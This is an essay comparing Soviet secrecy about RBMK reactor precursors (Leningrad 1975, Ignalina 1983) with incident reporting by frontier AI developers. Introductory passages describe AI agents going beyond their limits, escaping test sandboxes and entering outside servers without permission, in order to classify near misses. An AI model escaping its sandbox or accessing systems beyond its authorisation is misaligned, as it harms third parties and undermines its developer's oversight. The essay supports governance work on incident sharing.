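# Secrecy about near-misses: the RBMK reactor incidents before Chernobyl and incident sharing by AI developers

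## What the reader needs to know about the reactor, near-misses and AI agents

The RBMK is a nuclear power reactor that Soviet institutes designed in the 1960s. The Soviet Union built RBMKs at five sites: Leningrad, Kursk, Chernobyl, Smolensk and Ignalina. On 26 April 1986 the RBMK in Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, exploded. An accident at Leningrad in November 1975 and a test result at Ignalina, in Lithuania, late in 1983 had already pointed to weaknesses in the design. The operators at Chernobyl never learned what had caused the Leningrad accident, and nobody turned the Ignalina result into a rule they had to follow.

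People in nuclear power and aviation have long asked how an industry learns from near-misses and what keeps that knowledge from the people who need it. The question is now pressing for companies that build advanced AI. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes cases in which AI systems that act on their own through a computer have already gone past their intended limits and entered outside systems without permission. The company that runs such a system usually knows far more about the event than anyone else.

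### Incident, near miss and precursor

An incident is an unplanned event in which a system did something unsafe or unauthorised, whether or not anyone was harmed. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. A precursor is an event that revealed a fault that later caused, or could cause, a major accident.

Suppose a driver brakes for a red light, but the pedal sinks to the floor and the car rolls through an empty crossing. That is an incident, and it is also a near miss because a cyclist might have been there. The cause is a cracked brake hose. If the driver tops up the fluid, tells nobody, and the hose bursts a month later on a steep hill, the first event was a precursor of the second. It would still have been a precursor if the car had hit a parked van at the crossing. A mechanic who spots the crack during a service learns of the same fault without any incident.

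The two RBMK events were precursors, but neither was a textbook near miss. The Leningrad accident released radioactive material, so it was an accident in its own right. The Ignalina result came from measurements made during the start-up of a new reactor.

Official definitions are similar but not identical. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a near miss in its 2022 glossary as a significant event that could have resulted from an actual sequence of occurrences, and that did not happen only because of the conditions at the time. *Near Miss*, an entry in the process-safety glossary of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), also includes sequences that would have caused harm had they continued longer. The IAEA glossary counts near misses and precursors as kinds of incident, along with deliberate unauthorised acts. It also notes that the agency has used "incident"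 inconsistently, since some events that its safety standards class as accidents were only "incidents" on its 2008 scale for informing the public.

The term "near miss" came to nuclear power from aviation, according to the IAEA's *Trending of Low Level Events and Near Misses to Enhance Safety Performance* (2005). In it, the agency worried that a falling number of serious events at power plants could hide many smaller ones that nobody had recorded.

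### How the RBMK could speed up when told to stop

A reactor runs on a chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases heat and more neutrons, and some of those neutrons split further nuclei. Reactivity measures whether this reaction is growing or dying away. Power rises when reactivity is above zero and falls when it is below zero. Operators adjust reactivity with control rods, which absorb neutrons. In an emergency shutdown, or scram, the rods are supposed to go in together and end the reaction.

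In the RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons down, which makes them better at splitting uranium. Water runs up through tubes in the graphite, carries off the heat and boils, and the steam drives the turbines. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When more of it turns to steam, it absorbs fewer, while the graphite keeps slowing them. More steam could therefore raise the power, which would make more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and the void coefficient is the change in reactivity for a given change in the share of steam. This feedback can occur when the coefficient is positive.

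In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, the IAEA's safety advisers revised their 1986 account of the disaster and reprinted a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg. Both reports give reactivity in units of β, the share of neutrons that emerge with a delay after a nucleus splits. Below one β, the reaction can't grow without these delayed neutrons, which gives control rods and operators time to respond. Above one β, it can grow without them, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second.

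An RBMK became more dangerous with use, as its fuel burned up and operators removed the extra absorbers that the first load of fuel had needed. Turning all the water to steam would have changed reactivity by −2β in a reactor with fresh fuel, and by +4β to +5β in one that had settled into its normal refuelling routine. At Leningrad's first unit, measurements gave a void coefficient of −0.22β with 211 of the extra absorbers in place and +5.1β with 32. In the designers' analysis of a burst main pipe, reactivity rose to +2β and then turned negative, so the reactor would shut itself down. Calculations from 1980 onwards gave +5β and a runaway reaction.

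At normal power, other effects, chiefly the heating of the fuel, outweighed the steam's, and the reactor was stable. This was not assured at low power. The commission found no calculations or measurements of the void coefficient below half power, and no rule against operating the reactor at those levels.

The second weakness was in the control rods. Most of them had a length of graphite, called the displacer, hanging below the absorbing part. The displacer kept water from filling the channel when the rod was withdrawn, so that moving the rod changed reactivity more. When a rod was fully out, the graphite stood in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 m of water in the channel above it and 1.25 m below. On a scram signal, the rod moved down, and the absorber entered the top of the core and lowered reactivity there. At the bottom, the graphite pushed out the water and raised reactivity,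 because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water.

This is the positive scram effect. It would have mattered less in a small reactor, where a change in one part soon affects the rest. The RBMK's core was nearly 12 m across, and its upper and lower halves could behave almost like two reactors, so power could surge at the bottom faster than it dropped at the top. The size of the surge depended on how power was distributed across the core at that moment. The rods also moved slowly through the dangerous stretch. Each fitted its channel so closely that the water slowed it, and full insertion took 18 seconds. The emergency system that the Soviet Union fitted to these reactors after the accident acts within 2.5 seconds.

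Whether a scram began by braking or by accelerating depended largely on how many rods were already partly in. The operating reactivity margin (ORM) expresses this as the absorbing capacity still in the core, counted in equivalent rods. It is not a head count: a margin of 30 could correspond to about 100 rods, each lowered 1.4 m. The operating procedures set a minimum of 15. Studies after the accident worked out what a scram would do at different margins:

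| ORM (equivalent rods) | Effect of a scram in its first seconds |
|---|---|
| About 30 | Strong reduction in reactivity |
| About 15 | Reduction of less than one β over the first six seconds |
| 7 | Reactivity above its starting level for the first eight seconds |

Even the permitted minimum margin left little protection, and below it, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could raise power instead. A low margin also made the void coefficient more positive. The operators knew neither of these things and thought the margin was for keeping power evenly spread. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, which summarises the Soviet findings, nobody had told the operating organisation that the margin was vital to safety. The control room had no alarm for a low margin, and the computer that calculated it was some 50 m from the control desk and took 10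 to 15 minutes for each calculation.

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, the crew of Unit 4 was testing whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running as it spun down. The reactor was at less than a third of the power planned for the test, and nearly all the control rods were withdrawn. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds a power surge burst the fuel channels and destroyed the reactor. Two workers died from the explosions, and 28 people died from radiation sickness in the following weeks. Radioactive material fell over large parts of Europe.

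A reconstruction from data recorded about a minute before the operators pressed the shutdown button put the reactivity margin at 8 rods. That closely fits the positive scram effect but doesn't prove that it caused the surge. The IAEA's advisers said nobody knows for certain what started the surge. They thought steam had probably added some reactivity as the pumps slowed, and that the control rods were probably the decisive factor. They still blamed the crew for changing the test plan on the spot.

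### Who held the knowledge and who needed it

Six kinds of body had a part in the RBMK. INSAG-7 translates some of their names differently from most later histories.

| Body | Name in INSAG-7 | Part in the RBMK |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Medium Machine Building | Ministry for Intermediate Sized Machinery | Directed the reactor's design and research; supplied drawings and fuel |
| Power ministry | Ministry of Power | Responsible for the overall design, construction and running of the plants |
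| Chief designer (NIKIET) | Scientific Research and Design Institute for Power Technology | Designed the reactor, including its rods |
| Scientific manager | I. V. Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy | Responsible for the reactor's physics |
| Regulator | State Committee for the Supervision of Nuclear Power Safety | Approved safety reports and any departures from the rules |
| Plants | Leningrad, Kursk, Chernobyl, Smolensk, Ignalina | Operated the reactors |

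So the ministry that directed the reactor's design was not responsible for running the plants. The chief designer and the scientific manager both knew of the positive scram effect before 1986, but the control-room operators were the ones who could have kept enough rods in the core.

Until 1984 the nuclear regulator was a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the same ministry whose reactor it had to judge. It also depended on the designers to declare every point at which a plant's design broke the rules, so that it could decide whether to allow it. The rules required a list of these points, but the documents for Chernobyl's third and fourth units contained none. A commission later found that the design had broken nine articles of the nuclear safety regulations. Because nothing was declared, nobody drew up measures to compensate for the faults, and the operators' instructions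 did not describe the reactor they were actually running.

### AI agents, their testing and their near misses

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. According to the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on these companies, a model typically learns what it can do from data. Because nobody writes its behaviour line by line, the developer has no design drawing to check for a fault like the one in the RBMK's rods, and finds out much of what the model will do by trying it.

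An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or a terminal. A program gives the model a task in words, and the model replies with a command. The program runs the command and sends back the result, and the model then produces the next command. This can go on for hours without a person reading each step.

Developers test AI agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers, usually simulated, with no connection to the outside world or a tightly limited one. To find out whether an agent could help a criminal, a developer may tell it to break into a dummy server inside the sandbox. If someone has misconfigured the sandbox and left a route to the internet open, or the agent finds one, commands meant for the dummy server can reach a stranger's computer.

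If an agent gets out of its test environment by such a route and logs in to a company's server, but the developer stops it before it changes or copies anything, that is a near miss. If it had copied customer records, it would have done harm. An agent that tries to get out and fails because the barrier holds is harder to classify. The attempt was unauthorised, so it is an incident, but whether it could have caused serious harm depends on how close the barrier came to failing, and often only the developer has the logs that would show this.

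In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) offer a finer scale, drawn from safety science. A hazard is a dangerous condition in the system itself. A situation arises when something exposes the hazard to the outside world, and it may lead to a near miss or a harm event. Only near misses and harm events count as incidents. In the RBMK, the rod design was a hazard, which the Ignalina physicists measured in 1983. Running the reactor with nearly all its rods out was a situation.

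There is no generally agreed definition of an AI incident. Wei and Heim said so as of July 2025, and work from 2026 shows the same disagreement. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many governments borrow, requires that harm has occurred, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts alleged harms. An OECD survey cited in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) found that rules and databases differ on whether near misses count. The laws that require developers to report incidents also have their own definitions.

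AI agents can cause incidents that the older categories of security and safety were not designed for. Ordinary computer security assumes that an outsider attacks a system the victim runs. Safety reporting, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* distinguishes it, concerns protecting outsiders from the AI system. When a developer's agent breaks into another company's server, the event is a safety failure for the developer and a security breach for the other company, and the two might file different reports about it.

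The choice of definition would have mattered for the RBMK. A rule limited to incidents that caused harm would have covered the Leningrad accident but not the Ignalina result. Wei and Heim's working definition, which includes near misses, would probably have excluded the Ignalina result too, because nothing had yet gone wrong in an operating reactor. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses whether official arrangements for reporting AI incidents explicitly cover "near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks", and scores this separately from whether a reporting duty exists.

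## Leningrad 1975: how the real cause was kept from other plants

Unit 1 of the Leningrad station, beside the town of Sosnovy Bor and 70 km from the centre of Leningrad, was the first RBMK. It started up in 1973, and the Soviet Union meant to learn from it. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, by the historians Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), contains recollections that show some of this learning was shared openly. In 1972 Anatoly Aleksandrov, the project's scientific manager, told the builders that the state quickly needed the unit's operating experience to decide whether to build a whole series. One of the first shift managers counted 2,500 technical decisions that changed the original plans during construction and adjustment. The chief designer, Nikolai Dollezhal, said that many of the operators' suggestions went into later RBMKs at other stations. Chernobyl could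 therefore benefit from improvements made at Leningrad, but it did not receive a true account of the accident of 30 November 1975.

The main documentary source on that night is the report of Shteynberg's commission in the IAEA's INSAG-7. It quotes a ministry resolution of 1976 and the operating rules, and it confirms the date, a radioactive release and a very low reactivity margin. The only sources on who did what in the control room are memoirs and online comments, most written decades later. Yusov and colleagues rely mainly on Viktor Abakumov, a reactor control engineer on the shift, who blames Mikhail Karrask, the senior reactor control engineer. In his own published account, Karrask disagrees with Abakumov about credit and blame but accepts that the crew burned out a fuel channel.

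### The night of 30 November

The five operators on duty were taking one of the unit's two turbines out of service for repair. They ran its load down to zero and cut the reactor to half power. The next step was to disconnect the idle generator from the grid, but the turbine engineer mistakenly disconnected the other one, which was working at full load. That turbine's protection tripped, and the reactor's emergency shutdown followed.

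The crew now had to deal with xenon. Splitting uranium produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135, a strong absorber of neutrons. While a reactor runs, its neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. After a shutdown, the iodine keeps decaying and the xenon builds up. This is called xenon poisoning, and it can make returning to full power practically impossible for a day or two. The crew could restart at once, while the xenon was still building up, or let the reactor stop completely.

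According to Yusov and colleagues, who follow Abakumov here, the deputy head of the shift ordered the disconnected generator back on line as fast as possible. Karrask had to withdraw almost every manual control rod to overcome the xenon. Abakumov puts the operating reactivity margin at fewer than 8 rods by the time the reactor reached the lowest power at which operators can control it. Shteynberg's commission says only that it was well below 15 rods.

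Karrask restarted the reactor on the second attempt, but the chain reaction took hold only in the region around fuel channel 13-33, while the rest of the core stayed poisoned. He then raised the power quickly. A system that protected against lopsided power should have stopped him, but Abakumov says Karrask got round it by adjusting the signals from the detectors at the side of the core. Three engineers from the chief designer's institute, who sat on the inquiry, also recalled finding signs of human interference, though they named nobody.

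The fuel around channel 13-33 was now overheating. The metal cladding failed on many fuel elements, and the channel's tube burst. When an alarm showed moisture in the graphite, Karrask pressed the emergency shutdown button and the reactor stopped. The plant later unloaded nearly a hundred leaking fuel assemblies.

Contaminated water had poured into the graphite, and radioactive material escaped over the site and the town, where nobody warned the residents. Some of the material reached Scandinavia. Estimates of the release range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies (roughly 5 to 55 petabecquerels). Yusov and colleagues call the effects on people and the environment minor, but that is hard to say with confidence when the estimates differ by a factor of ten. The accident is rated level 3 on the International Nuclear Event Scale, and Chernobyl is rated level 7.

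About three-quarters of the staff at start-up were seasoned professionals, many from the ministry's plants in Siberia and the Urals. Abakumov says experienced people took the risk because of the production plan. A two-hour stoppage could mean losing more than a million kilowatt-hours, and the chief engineer, himself following orders from above, had created a working atmosphere in which output came ahead of rules that seemed safe to bend. Abakumov adds that a less skilled operator could not have restarted the reactor in that state.

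He also thinks the accident could not have escalated as Chernobyl did, because the steam feedback in that reactor was not strong enough at the time. Karrask complained that the crew had saved the country from a disaster and been reprimanded for it.

### The declared cause and the private one

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building held an inquiry. Its findings remain unpublished, and the versions of its recommendations in the technical literature differ. Yusov and colleagues report that the official cause was a manufacturing defect that made a fuel channel burst.

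The explanation that a tube was badly made was useless to other plants. It concerned the people who made and inspected tubes, but gave operators no reason to hesitate before restarting a poisoned reactor with its rods out, and designers no reason to re-examine the core. It was also convenient for the ministry, which was responsible for both the reactor's design and the station.

The ministry reprimanded the station's director and chief engineer, the heads of the design institutes and the control-room crew, which did not fit the explanation that a tube was defective. Viktor Dmitriev, a nuclear-safety scientist whose account the historians also use, writes that the inquiry found the operators blameless and that nobody mentioned the chief designer's responsibility. His account and the reprimands are hard to reconcile while the inquiry's findings remain closed.

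The inquiry may not have had all the facts either. An anonymous commenter who claimed to have witnessed its work wrote in 2019 that much about the reactor's behaviour before the accident stayed hidden from it. This is weak evidence, and the designer's engineers did notice the interference with the detectors, but the crew had good reason to say little.

The best documentary evidence of what insiders thought is a ministry resolution of 5–6 May 1976, described in the IAEA's reprint. It set up a commission to work out basic requirements for future RBMK designs, not to explain the accident. The resolution listed what would happen to the fuel if cooling failed as an unresolved question. The emergency system had to cut power fast enough to offset the reactivity that steam would add. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. The commission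 recommended that the institute and the chief designer review the institute's calculations together, do more, and then propose what to do.

People inside the ministry were evidently no longer willing to rely on the designers' analysis, in which the reactor would shut itself down if a main pipe burst. But the Soviet Union fitted a faster shutdown system only after Chernobyl.

Shteynberg's commission concluded from the resolution that those who adopted it understood that the Leningrad accident was caused by the reactor's design, not the operators' errors. The commission called the explanation of a manufacturing defect "not very convincing". Its conclusion is reasonable but goes further than the passages quoted. They deal with burst pipes and lost cooling water, whereas the trouble at Leningrad began when the crew restarted a poisoned reactor. The passages show that within six months of the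 accident the ministry and its institutes doubted that the shutdown system was fast enough, but they don't show how anyone explained channel 13-33.

On 1 December 1975, the day after the accident, the Council of Ministers approved the technical design of Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4. The date is probably a coincidence, since the papers had gone to the Council two months earlier.

### Who could see the file

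According to the IAEA's reprint, a 1966 decree made the Ministry of Medium Machine Building responsible for building the Leningrad station and the power ministry responsible for operating it. By 1975, however, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building was operating it too. This ministry ran the nuclear weapons programme, and its dull name was chosen to discourage curiosity. The power ministry was in charge of Kursk and Chernobyl, which were preparing to start reactors of the same type.

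What people could learn about the accident depended on which of the two ministries they worked for. Yusov and colleagues describe the inquiry as internal, with no provision for sharing its results with specialists elsewhere. Dmitriev writes that the power ministry's representatives could not take part in it or even read its papers. As a rule, only officials with access and the station's own staff knew about an accident at a Soviet nuclear station.

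Vitaly Borets, a Chernobyl employee, was training at Leningrad when the accident happened, though he did not see it. The next day he went to the control room and tried to read the shift log. According to his 2009 memoir, he could not, because the director had forbidden staff to share such information with people from the power ministry.

Borets was already in the control room of a station that belonged to the weapons ministry, but he could not see the log because he worked for another ministry. This looks more like one ministry keeping its affairs from another than like classification in the strict sense, where access depends on a person's clearance. Yusov and colleagues cite no classification order for the accident. The ban may have rested on law, on a ministry instruction or on the director's own judgement. Which of these it was made little difference to Chernobyl, since their account mentions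 no procedure by which a plant under the power ministry could ask for the findings.

Yusov and colleagues conclude that barriers around the ministry stopped the truth about Leningrad from spreading, and they count this as an indirect factor in the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's advisers agree that Chernobyl's operating staff did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident, but they attribute this to poor communication between the operating organisations. The director's ban, if Borets remembers it correctly, was more deliberate than poor communication, and so was the declared cause, if the people who announced it knew it was false.

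Secrecy between ministries does not explain everything, however. Chernobyl's own Unit 1 had a fuel failure in 1982, and no ministry boundary separated the plant's managers from that accident. The IAEA's advisers name it as another warning, and say that the 1975 and 1982 accidents together led at most to very limited changes in design and operating practice.

### What did reach Chernobyl

Other plants did receive equipment changes. In 1976, the Soviet authorities decided to make the reactor more stable by raising the fuel's uranium-235 content from 1.8% to 2% and installing automatic controls that responded to local changes in power. Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4 used the richer fuel from the start, and each had 211 control rods, compared with 179 in the first RBMKs. Yusov and colleagues cite an account that describes such changes as a serious modernisation resulting from the inquiry.

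The changes addressed a real problem, since uneven power had destroyed the channel at Leningrad, but they did not correct the feedback from steam or the slow shutdown. Even with the richer fuel and a margin of 26 to 30 rods, the void coefficient approached +5β as the fuel burned up. This supports the IAEA advisers' harsher judgment.

A rule on the margin also reached Chernobyl. Its operating procedures, quoted in the IAEA's reprint, called for a margin of at least 26 to 30 rods in steady running at full power. Below 26, the crew needed the chief engineer's permission to continue. At 15, they had to shut the reactor down at once.

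Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer and the senior officer present on the night of the explosion, wrote in *How it was* (1991) that the limits of 26 and 15 rods came into the regulations after the Leningrad accident. The account that Yusov and colleagues cite also dates the 15-rod minimum to that time. Some lower limit may have existed earlier, because Abakumov describes the Leningrad crew's margin of fewer than 8 rods as a breach of the rules in force on the night of the accident.

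Dyatlov's main point was that staff at Chernobyl and the other RBMK plants thought the rule was meant to manage the distribution of power, and that the reactor's documentation did not mention the positive scram effect. He was not a neutral witness, because he was arguing that the design alone was to blame. NEI Magazine, which published his article, notes that he was imprisoned over the accident from December 1986 to October 1990.

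The text of the rules supports him on this point, though. The passage on the margin tells managers to review it to maintain "steady power density fields". The procedures' list of important parameters for controlling the reactor omitted the margin. A design document set the absolute minimum at 10 rods instead of 15. Shteynberg's commission concluded that the procedures did not treat the margin as a safety limit whose breach could cause an accident.

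The designers had better information. In a 1980 study later used for the third stage of the Chernobyl plant, the chief designer's institute listed the factors that affected the reactor's nuclear safety. The institute noted that a lower margin made nearly all the reactivity coefficients more positive, and that at low power the heat could concentrate in one part of the core at more than ten times the average. These were roughly the conditions that had wrecked channel 13-33. Shteynberg's commission says that the designers and the people who wrote the standard procedures did not tell plant staff about the dangers because they had not grasped how serious the consequences of an operator's action could be. Dyatlov partly agreed. He thought the institutes knew of the shutdown fault but did not clearly understand it. He also suggested that they kept quiet because operators would have been hard to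 find if the dangers were known.

Operators who are given a limit without the reason for it are more likely to argue about how to count. On the morning of 25 April 1986, as Unit 4's power was being reduced, the plant computer put the margin at 13.2 rods, which under the rule required a shutdown. The senior reactor control engineer noted in the log that the computer had ignored the 12 partly inserted rods under automatic control, and the crew carried on. Dyatlov maintained that with those rods included the margin was at least 15. Shteynberg's commission disagreed and held that the reactor ran below the limit from about 07:00 to 13:30. It assumed that the staff had broken the rule deliberately, but it did not think this breach had caused the accident.

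After a short shutdown, the rules let operators raise power again only if the reactivity margin before the shutdown had been large enough: 30 rods for a reactor that had been below half power, and up to 50 for one near full power. If the margin fell to 15 rods during the restart and kept falling, they had to drop all the rods. These rules cover the Leningrad manoeuvre almost exactly, although the passages quoted do not mention Leningrad.

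At 00:28 on 26 April, Unit 4's power collapsed from about 500 MW of heat to roughly 30 MW. The procedures defined a short shutdown as a reduction to zero power, but did not say whether that meant the heat produced or the rate of fission. The fission recorder read zero for about five minutes, and the heat recorder never went below 30 MW. If this counted as a shutdown, the crew needed a margin of 30 rods beforehand to restart. By Dyatlov's figures they had 24 at midnight, so they would have had to leave the reactor off. If it counted as a partial reduction, they could raise the power again. Dyatlov insisted that it was a partial reduction.

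They withdrew more rods to overcome the xenon, as Karrask had done, and held the reactor at 200 MW. The core was poisoned however a shutdown was defined, so the definition did not change the physical danger.

That evening a deputy head of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building telephoned the director of the Leningrad station. Yusov and colleagues quote the director's recollection that the deputy minister began by telling him to keep to the operating rules.

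## Ignalina 1983: how a warning was sent and changed nothing

Eight years after the Leningrad accident, physicists measured the fault in the RBMK's control rods directly. This time the chief designer wrote to the plants about it, including those under the other ministry, and the director of Chernobyl was on the mailing list. Yet the crew who pressed the shutdown button at Chernobyl in April 1986 did not know about the fault.

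### What the start-up tests measured

Two new RBMKs, Unit 4 at Chernobyl and the larger, 1,500-megawatt Unit 1 at Ignalina, went through physical start-up in November and December 1983. At this stage, specialists load the fuel, start a chain reaction at very low power and measure how the reactor responds. They also calibrate the control rods by moving them a known distance, singly or in groups, and working out how much reactivity they remove.

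Some of the rods added reactivity when they began to move down from the top. A letter of 2 February 1984, available in English translation on the website Forgotten Chernobyl, gives the figures. A manual control rod at Ignalina added up to 0.01β during its first 1.5 m of travel, and four automatic control rods added 0.03β over their first 2.5 m. When the physicists lowered the 24 emergency rods, reactivity also rose by 0.03β before it fell. Calibration at Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4 had produced slightly smaller rises.

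A reactivity rise of 0.03β is less than a hundredth of what steam could add in an RBMK with well-used fuel. But the tests took place in freshly fuelled reactors, so they measured the effect of the rods without the steam feedback that would later amplify it.

Some specialists saw the danger anyway. The commissions in charge of the start-ups proposed limiting how far operators could withdraw the manual rods, redesigning the rods to remove the water beneath them, and cooling the rod channels with a thin film of water. On 23 December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute, the scientific manager, went further in a letter that Shteynberg's commission quotes. Its specialists described what happens when a reactor drops to half power, for example because one turbine is switched off. Xenon then reduces the operating reactivity margin and distorts the power distribution between the top and bottom of the core.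 They warned that an emergency shutdown in this state might add reactivity, and that a fuller analysis would probably uncover "other dangerous situations".

Chernobyl's Unit 4 was close to this state for much of 25 April 1986, at half power with one turbine off and a low margin.

### The letter of 2 February 1984

The letter almost certainly came from NIKIET, the chief designer's institute, though Forgotten Chernobyl credits it to Ignalina's operators. The sender is given as post box A-7291, which the translator identifies as NIKIET, and the institute's deputy head, Y. M. Cherkashov, signed it. Ignalina's director is among the recipients, which would be odd if his own staff had written it. Shteynberg's commission also attributes a letter of the same date, with the same main recommendation, to NIKIET. The reference numbers differ slightly, probably because of a copying error.

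The designers wrote this document themselves. It described their own fault in a reassuring tone, whereas a document from the plant's operators would have been a warning to the designers.

Cherkashov explained the effect correctly. He wrote that reactivity rose only when rods started from their highest position and the neutrons were concentrated in the lower part of the core. In normal operation, up to a few dozen rods were already partly inserted, and their absorption would hide the effect. That was why nobody had ever seen reactivity rise when all the rods dropped together. "Therefore, we deal with a known phenomenon," he concluded, adding that decisions on it had already been made.

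Both statements were partly true. In February 1977 the chief designer had proposed that an emergency signal should also send the shortened rods, which enter from below, into the bottom of the core. According to Shteynberg's commission, the purpose was to offset the reactivity added by the other rods, so the institute probably knew of the effect nearly seven years before it wrote to the plants. It had also dealt with the worst case. The automatic rods had 2.5 m of water below their graphite, about twice as much as the others, and Cherkashov reported that all operating units had cut the graphite off them. The remaining proposals fared worse:

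| Remedy | Who proposed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of fully withdrawn rods | Start-up commissions, scientific manager, chief designer | Nobody imposed a limit before the accident. Afterwards all rods except the shortened ones had to be at least 1.2 m into the core |
| Change the rods to remove the water beneath the graphite | Start-up commissions, scientific manager, chief designer | Not done before the accident. New rods replaced the old ones afterwards |
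| Send the shortened rods in on an emergency signal | Chief designer, 1977 | Most units, including Chernobyl 4, did not adopt it before the accident |

Cherkashov also suggested studying how the best operators controlled the power distribution and adding their practice to the instructions. He wanted to revive a film-cooled rod channel with no graphite, which engineers had dropped from an earlier design for lack of testing. He called reducing the core's height from 7 m to 6 m a "radical solution" and noted that it would also save uranium. He wrote that work on these tasks was under way.

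### A limit that did not match the existing rule

The only quick remedy was a limit on withdrawn rods. Cherkashov proposed that in an RBMK-1000, the type at Chernobyl, operators should fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the rest at least 0.5 m inside the core.

This would have left 61 of Unit 4's 211 rods partly inserted. If each half-metre of rod had the same effect anywhere in the 7 m core, 61 rods inserted by 0.5 m would be worth 61 × 0.5 ÷ 7, or about 4.4 full rods. This estimate is rough because a rod's effect varies along its length and some of the 211 were shortened rods. Shteynberg's commission similarly found that the recommendation would have permitted a margin of 3 to 5 rods.

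A crew could therefore have complied with Cherkashov's limit with a margin of 5 rods or fewer, although the operating procedures required 15. That is lower than Unit 4's margin of about 8 rods shortly before the explosion.

The limit might still have done some good. It would presumably have been added to the 15-rod rule, so a crew that obeyed both would have had to keep 15. Shteynberg's commission also thought that it would have weakened the initial push, because the rods already in the core would have had their absorbers among the neutrons. But Cherkashov did not mention the 15-rod rule or say that a low margin made a scram dangerous. His reassurance depended on a few dozen rods being partly inserted, and his proposed limit did not ensure that they would be far enough in.

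The Kurchatov specialists made a more cautious proposal for a temporary limit while the designers changed the rods and analysed accidents using the measured effects. The commission thought these steps might have prevented the accident if anyone had taken them.

### Why nobody acted

The authorities had a chance to return to the matter on 28 December 1984, when the Interdepartmental Science and Technology Council on Nuclear Power approved proposals for bringing the existing RBMKs partly into line with the safety rules. Shteynberg's commission found that the experts who drafted the proposals had ignored features of the reactor that played an important part in the Chernobyl accident.

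The IAEA's advisers wrote that there was apparently a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never arise. This is the best-documented explanation, because Cherkashov's letter gives the reasoning behind that view, but the reasoning was weaker than it looked. V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute wrote in a 1987 report, quoted by the commission, that the power ministry had taken too little notice of repeated unusual signals after scrams. The signals came from the systems that detect excessive power and excessively fast power increases. Such signals would be expected if the rods had sometimes raised the power first, although Volkov's remark does not prove that they had. The Kurchatov letter also shows that not everyone held this view.

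The institutes were poorly equipped to test it. To calculate how an RBMK would behave, they needed a three-dimensional model of the core that simulated neutrons, heat and steam together over time. Soviet computers were outdated, and according to Shteynberg's commission such models became available only shortly before the accident. The designers knew the direction of the effect but had not worked out how large it could become.

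There is good evidence that the industry put output first. The control system's designers argued in their design papers that an RBMK supplying a large part of its grid's electricity could not drop its rods rapidly on an emergency signal, as was usual practice. They chose a controlled reduction in power instead, and reserved a full shutdown for a complete loss of electricity to the plant. Shteynberg's commission concluded that the designers had judged the emergency system by how well it served the power supply. It also found that rewards and penalties at most nuclear plants encouraged staff to choose production over safety when the two conflicted.

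For example, the plant put Chernobyl 4 into operation in December 1983 without testing whether a slowing turbine could power the pumps, although the commission thought this should have been part of the checks before operation. In trials at Unit 3 in 1982, the turbine had failed to produce enough electricity for long enough. The test on the night of the explosion was another attempt to show that it could.

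No published document shows that managers skipped the test or set aside the rod limit to meet a target, but the pressure at the time is easy to see. A Russian-language article published by the IAEA cited a June 1983 Communist Party meeting that had stressed the special importance of nuclear power. The article listed Ignalina 1 and Chernobyl 4 among the reactors added that year and called the start of Ignalina a new victory for the power engineers.

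A lack of money may have delayed new rods. The Chernobyl plant's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, describes a chronic shortage of funds for safety research and testing, and says that the Soviet Union spent less than a tenth as much as the United States on demonstrating that its plants were safe. But a limit on withdrawn rods needed no new equipment. It would have raised fuel costs, because rods left in the core absorb neutrons that could have split uranium. When the authorities required a larger margin after the accident, the reactors needed fuel with more uranium-235. None of the surviving letters mentions this cost, so it is only a plausible reason for leaving the limit out.

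Divided responsibility explains the lack of action better than rivalry between the ministries does. Rivalry explains less here than at Leningrad because the letter went to both sides. According to Shteynberg's commission, the plants and the power ministry could not make important decisions without approval from the chief designer, the scientific manager, the plant's general designer and the regulator. Of these four, only the regulator was responsible for the decisions. Each organisation could regard the rods as someone else's task. After the accident, a government commission blamed the power ministry for not pressing the designers to improve the reactor, and the Ministry of Medium Machine Building for not improving it in time. Chernobyl NPP reports that the authorities kept these findings secret and published only those against the plant's managers.

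Prestige is harder to assess as a motive. Chernobyl NPP recalls the slogan that Soviet reactors were the best in the world and the claim, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, that such an accident was impossible under socialism. It also says that the authorities and leading scientists blocked objective assessments of Soviet reactors. This is a later judgement by an organisation that had borne much of the blame. It probably describes the mood accurately, but it does not show that anyone rejected the rod limit to protect the country's reputation.

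### Telling the plants without telling the operators

The IAEA's advisers wrote that the chief designer had passed the discovery on to the other RBMK plants. The Shteynberg commission, whose report is printed as an annex to theirs, agreed but added that nobody explained the danger to the staff. The mailing list largely resolves the apparent contradiction, because it shows that the letter went to the plants' directors. Cherkashov addressed it to the head of a Moscow organisation known only by its post-box number, and sent copies to the directors of Kursk, Chernobyl (Viktor Bryukhanov), Smolensk and Ignalina. Another copy went to a post box in the Leningrad region, possibly that of the Leningrad plant, which the weapons ministry ran.

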